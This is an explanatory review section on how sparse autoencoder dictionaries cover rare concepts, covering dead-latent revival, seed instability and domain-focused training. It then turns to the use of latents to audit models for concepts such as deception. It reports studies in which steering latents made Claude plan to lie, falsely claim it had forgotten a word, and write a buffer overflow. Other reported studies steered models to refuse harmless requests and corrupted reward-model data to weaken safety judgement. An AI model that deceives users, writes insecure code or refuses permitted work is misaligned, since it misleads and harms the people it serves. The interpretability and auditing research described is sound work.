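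AuxK uses every training token, but common errors dominate its gradient. These errors may persist if some common features are not single directions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study feature manifolds, which are features that vary along a curve or surface. A feature that varies around a circle needs only two dimensions, but one latent can point at only one place on the circle. More latents can divide the circle into smaller arcs, and each added latent lowers the loss slightly.

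Their model treats training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. An ordinary feature needs one latent, and a second adds nothing. If all features are ordinary, a dictionary of $N$ latents represents the $N$ most common features.

Now suppose the most common feature is a manifold whose error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents, and the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $D$ ordinary features have latents, the best allocation makes the next latent equally valuable in either place:

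$$\beta\,n^{-(1+\beta)}=D^{-(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.1$ and 100 million latents, this gives about 3.3 million ordinary features, and the other 97 million latents all describe one manifold. Michaud and colleagues' simulation gave about 3 million features for the same number of latents.

The same formula gives a much less encouraging estimate of what revival adds. Going from 12 million to 34 million alive latents would raise the number of ordinary features from about 0.7 million to 1.5 million, so only about one revived latent in 27 would represent a new feature.

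Templeton and colleagues' frequency threshold does not rule out the possibility that most latents represent the manifold. In that case, the rarest feature with its own latent has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$, which is close to the $1/N$ pattern they observed if $\beta$ is small. The threshold shows how rare a concept can be and still have a latent, but not how many latents represent new concepts.

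Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows the frequencies or shapes of a language model's features. In their tests on artificial data, some manifolds took up thousands of latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, as the strength of a real feature might, adding latents to a manifold soon stopped reducing the loss. Their model also assumes that features never overlap, which is not true of real features.

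Other evidence suggests that larger dictionaries do add new features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain conditions a dictionary with too few atoms still recovers some of the true ones, starting with the most common. As the dictionary grows, it keeps those and adds rarer ones. The conditions include a suitable sparsity level and enough inputs in which each feature appears without the others.

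One example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. If their vocabulary is very small, a single word for "sidewalk-tree" would save space. But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon become more efficient.

One test of the theory used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. In three hierarchies, covering word prefixes, geography and species, dictionaries of 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered every level better than smaller ones did. Some general features disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned in larger dictionaries.

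These results suggest that extra working latents can represent rarer features without losing common ones, which is encouraging for revival. But these latents were added before training, and revived latents may not develop in the same way. The largest dictionary had 131,072 latents, far fewer than the dictionaries in which most latents were dead.

### Features with little effect on the loss

A feature that occurs with frequency $f$ and strength $a$ contributes about $fa^2$ to the average squared error if the dictionary misses it. Missing a feature that is a hundred times rarer than another and a tenth as strong therefore adds one ten-thousandth as much error. Training favours the stronger and more common feature as a result, and so do revival methods that rely on reconstruction error.

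A feature can be important even if it has little effect on the reconstruction error. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and sparsity but preserve different information. For each reconstruction, Deshpande asks how well a linear classifier refitted to it can match the predictions of one fitted to the original activations.

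The difference is easiest to see when a method must keep some directions of variation and drop others. If a direction has total variance $s$, measured relative to the classifier's regularisation strength, dropping it adds $s$ to the squared error. The cost to an average classifier is only

$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2 .$$

For a strong direction with $s=100$ and a weak one with $s=1$, the squared errors are 100 and 1, while the classifier losses are 0.98 and 0.25. The strong direction ranks first on both measures. But if researchers care more than four times as much about tasks that depend on the weak direction, its weighted classifier loss is larger, which favours keeping it.

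Deshpande adds this penalty to the usual loss. On synthetic data, where he specified in advance which weak features mattered, the distortion of predictions that depended on them fell by about a quarter, with no visible increase in reconstruction error. On GPT-2 small, where he gave all tasks equal weight, the average distortion fell by about 11%.

However, the information did not become easier to find in individual latents, since classifiers that used only a few latents did not improve in a test on a Pythia model. The method can keep a weak concept readable from the whole reconstruction without giving it a latent of its own. It protects particular concepts only if someone names the relevant tasks beforehand.

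Weak features may also be hard to recover because other features interfere with them. According to the theory in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature that shares its dimensions with many others comes out weaker than it is, and if the interference is severe enough, it vanishes from the autoencoder's code. Reviving a latent does not remove that interference.

### Latents that depend on the random seed

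A latent for a rare concept may appear in one training run but not in another. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few were near that average, since many appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They were also more likely to respond to spelling. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

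Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared from one run to another, together they covered much the same subspace in every run. Different runs seem to divide the same part of activation space differently.

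A frequency of 0.18% is about once in 560 tokens, far more often than once in 10 million. If latents that common can depend on the seed, a latent for a much rarer concept may be even less dependable. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise reports that frequent features are mostly stable, rare ones vary widely, and often fewer than half of all features are the same between runs.

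Small dictionaries are more consistent across training runs. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), researchers trained a dictionary of only 15 latents five times, and 93.3% of the latents matched between runs. They compare this with the roughly 30% that earlier researchers found in large dictionaries. A dictionary of 15 latents has no room for rare concepts, so its stability does not help cover them.

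Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. These were more stable than ordinary dictionaries and reconstructed activations about as well. But for rare concepts, this method has the same weakness as K-SVD's replacement rule, because a correct latent that only one run learned would be among the first discarded.

### Training on chosen text

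If a concept is too rare in general text, researchers can train the autoencoder on text where it is more common. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might occur once in a million in selected text. A dictionary with about a million alive latents would then have an even chance of representing it, by Templeton and colleagues' threshold. This assumes that the threshold depends on the autoencoder's training text and not on the language model's. Their experiment could not separate the two, because both were trained on similar text.

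Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, provide some evidence that the text used to train an autoencoder matters. They started with a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma 2B. They then used a retrieval system and about 9,200 tokens of physics writing to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a general web collection, and continued training the dictionary on that text.

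Coverage was measured by projecting each latent's atom onto the model's vocabulary, listing the ten tokens it promoted most, and counting how many tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare tokens than a dictionary that continued training on general text. Both used the same language model, so the difference came from the autoencoder's training. A test with toxic text gave similar results for the retrieval methods.

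They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed tokens. With $N$ tokens in a batch and a loss of $L_i$ on token $i$, it is

$$\frac1t\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{tL_i}\right).$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. A larger $t$ gives more weight to the tokens with the highest loss. Suppose one token in a batch of 4,096 has a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of 1. With $t=2$, that token receives about 42% of the weight in the gradient, compared with 0.02% under the ordinary average.

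Muhamed and colleagues found that this loss improved concept detection but gave less precise control over the concepts. Like K-SVD's replacement rule, the loss may favour noisy tokens over ones that contain a rare concept.

Training on a narrow domain also improves reconstruction. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The medical dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than general dictionaries of the same size. They also left less error that a linear function of the activations could predict, which suggests they missed fewer linear features. Some of their latents represented specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

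Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, froze the weights of the general dictionary and trained 1,024 new latents to reconstruct what it missed on a billion tokens from one domain. They then added the new latents' output to that of the original dictionary. The table shows the variance explained for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Text | General dictionary | With 1,024 added latents |
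|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| United Nations debates | 69% | 77% |
| General text | 72% | 72% |

Training the whole dictionary on the debates raised the variance explained on the debates to 85% but lowered it on general text from 72% to 52%. Adding latents avoided that drop.

One of their comparisons comes close to testing revival on chosen text. They added 1,024 latents with random weights to the general dictionary and trained only the new latents on the debates. The extended dictionary explained 77% of the variance, the same as their main method, with slightly more latents active per token. For a known domain, the choice of text may therefore matter more than how new latents are initialized. Resetting a few thousand dead latents and training them on text about a particular risk might work similarly.

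None of these methods helps with a concept that nobody thought to look for. Higher explained variance also does not show that a dictionary has learned a domain's rare concepts, because the domain's common vocabulary and style account for much of the variance.

### Safety uses of latents

Templeton and colleagues found latents for many safety-related topics. Examples from the 1-million-latent dictionary include unsafe code, sycophantic praise and secrecy. The 34-million-latent dictionary includes latents for backdoors in code, biological weapons, manipulation, and "treacherous turns", in which someone betrays others after gaining their trust or an advantage.

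They did not report whether each safety-relevant latent in one dictionary had a counterpart in the others. Their published examples are not enough to determine this, because they used targeted prompts to look for latents and did not try to list them all. Peng and colleagues' 70% is an average over all kinds of latents in embedding models, so it does not show how often safety-relevant ones recur.

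Some of the latents affect behaviour. Setting the unsafe-code latent to five times its highest observed value made Claude write a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. Raising the secrecy latent made it plan to lie to the user. When the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, it falsely claimed that it had. Raising a latent for internal conflict, or one for honesty, made it reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

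Templeton and colleagues warn that the experiments did not show that the latents are useful for safety, although they might be. Activations much larger than normal can also produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for three instruction-following Qwen3 models. They took one example of a harmful request and a refusal, and selected latents that fired often and strongly on the words of the refusal. Raising selected latents steered the models towards refusing requests. The aim was to make the models refuse even harmless requests, and a response counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The test therefore shows that the latents can control refusal, but does not show that they recognise harm.

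*SAFER* (2025) examines a reward model, which scores responses during the training of another model. It compares latent activations on preferred and rejected responses to safety-related prompts. GPT-4o then rates the latents that differ most for their relevance to safety, and the method keeps those with the top score. The researchers used these latents to choose which training examples to corrupt, to make the reward model worse at judging safety, and which to remove, to make it better.

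A useful latent may still offer little that simpler tools don't. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), researchers looked for the single latent that best predicted the labels in each of many data sets. Some of these latents made sense, but others appeared unrelated to the task. The researchers note that ordinary classifiers might have led to the same findings. In their view, autoencoders have the advantage of separating several independent features, whereas a classifier gives one overall direction.

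In their case studies, Templeton and colleagues compared latents with simple directions, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on a few negative examples from the average on a few positive ones. The directions did worse than the latents. The team could not interpret them from the text that activated them, and in most cases could not use them to steer the model. More labelled examples might change this result.

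No published experiment appears to test directly how revival affects the coverage of safety-relevant concepts. The closest positive result about preventing deaths is from Simon and colleagues, who achieved a gain in protein concepts by centring the activations. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) reports that a revival loss improved "latent coverage". For each dead latent, the method finds the example in the current batch with the highest pre-activation and trains the latent to reconstruct it. But the researchers' aim was to choose training data, and they did not test safety concepts.

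A direct test of revival's effect on coverage would be to train the same dictionary with and without revival, on the same text and from several seeds, and then check each version for a fixed list of safety-relevant concepts. Each concept would need labelled examples and an estimate of how often it occurs in the training text. Including unrelated concepts of similar frequency would show whether any gain was specific to safety. Without such a test, a low share of dead latents is not evidence that a dictionary covers the concepts an auditor cares about.

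### When no latent for a concept turns up

Suppose a researcher searches a dictionary for a latent that represents deception and finds none. How much this reveals about the model depends on $q$, the probability that the search would find such a latent if the model represents deception. If the researcher was 90% sure beforehand that it does, and the search never finds a latent for a concept the model lacks, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

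| Chance of finding a latent if the model has the concept | Probability that it has the concept, after finding none |
|---|---|
| 30% | 86% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |

Claude certainly knew the London boroughs, and the search found latents for 60% of them, which gives a real value for $q$. At that rate, a failed search should lower the researcher's confidence only from 90% to 78%. For concepts well below the frequency threshold, a failed search would be almost uninformative.

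A concept that is too rare for one dictionary will probably be too rare for others trained on the same text, so searching more dictionaries helps less than it would if the searches were independent. Five independent searches, each with a 60% chance of success, would all fail only 1% of the time. Repeated runs are more useful for finding latents that depend on the seed.

The concept may also be present without having its own latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A search that relies on labels can also miss a useful latent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the best latent for predicting whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women.

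Finding a latent solves only part of the problem, because it may not fire when the concept is present. One cause is absorption. Another is competition for the $k$ places in a TopK code, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by rewording texts without changing their meaning. On GPT-2, common latents that fired on the original text almost always fired on the reworded one too. Latents active on 0.5% to 5% of the sample fired again only about 50% to 65% of the time, depending on the settings.

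Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size had little effect on the rarer latents' chance of firing again after rewording, but raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered it from 64.5% to 49.7%. With a larger $k$, more latents score close to the cut-off, where a small change can push them out of the code. Rewording removed 94% of the active latents closest to the cut-off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

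This complicates the choice of $k$. A higher $k$ reduced dead latents in Wang and colleagues' experiments and improved reconstruction in this one, but made the rarer latents less dependable. Huang and colleagues partly corrected the problem by training latents that fire on the original text to outrank their closest competitors on the reworded text, which raised the chance of firing again by about 9 percentage points. They excluded latents that fired on fewer than 0.5% of inputs because those latents had too few examples, so the experiment does not cover concepts nearly as rare as one in 10 million.

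If labelled examples are available, classifiers can narrow down why a latent is missing. If a linear classifier detects the concept in the original activations, the layer contains the information. If a second classifier trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction does much worse, the dictionary has lost it. If both classifiers do well but no single latent detects the concept well, the information is spread over several latents. If neither classifier works, the concept may be absent, or it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. A successful classifier does not show that the model uses the information.

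The choice of examples matters especially for deception. Text about lying is common, so a large dictionary probably has latents for it. But a model deceiving its own user may hardly occur in the text used to train the dictionary. Templeton et al. trained theirs without any conversations in Claude's chat format, and He et al. used educational web pages, even though their models were built to follow instructions.

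Latents sometimes respond to both abstract discussions of a concept and concrete examples of it. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responded both to discussions of security vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code, and many latents responded to images although the dictionary was trained only on text. They hope that a dictionary trained on abstract discussions of a danger will also detect specific cases. But a latent that fires on a story about betrayal may not fire when the model misleads someone, and if it does fire, that does not prove the model is lying. In the test with the forgotten word, the latent that first drew the researchers' attention represented internal conflict, so a search limited to latents labelled "deception" would have missed it.
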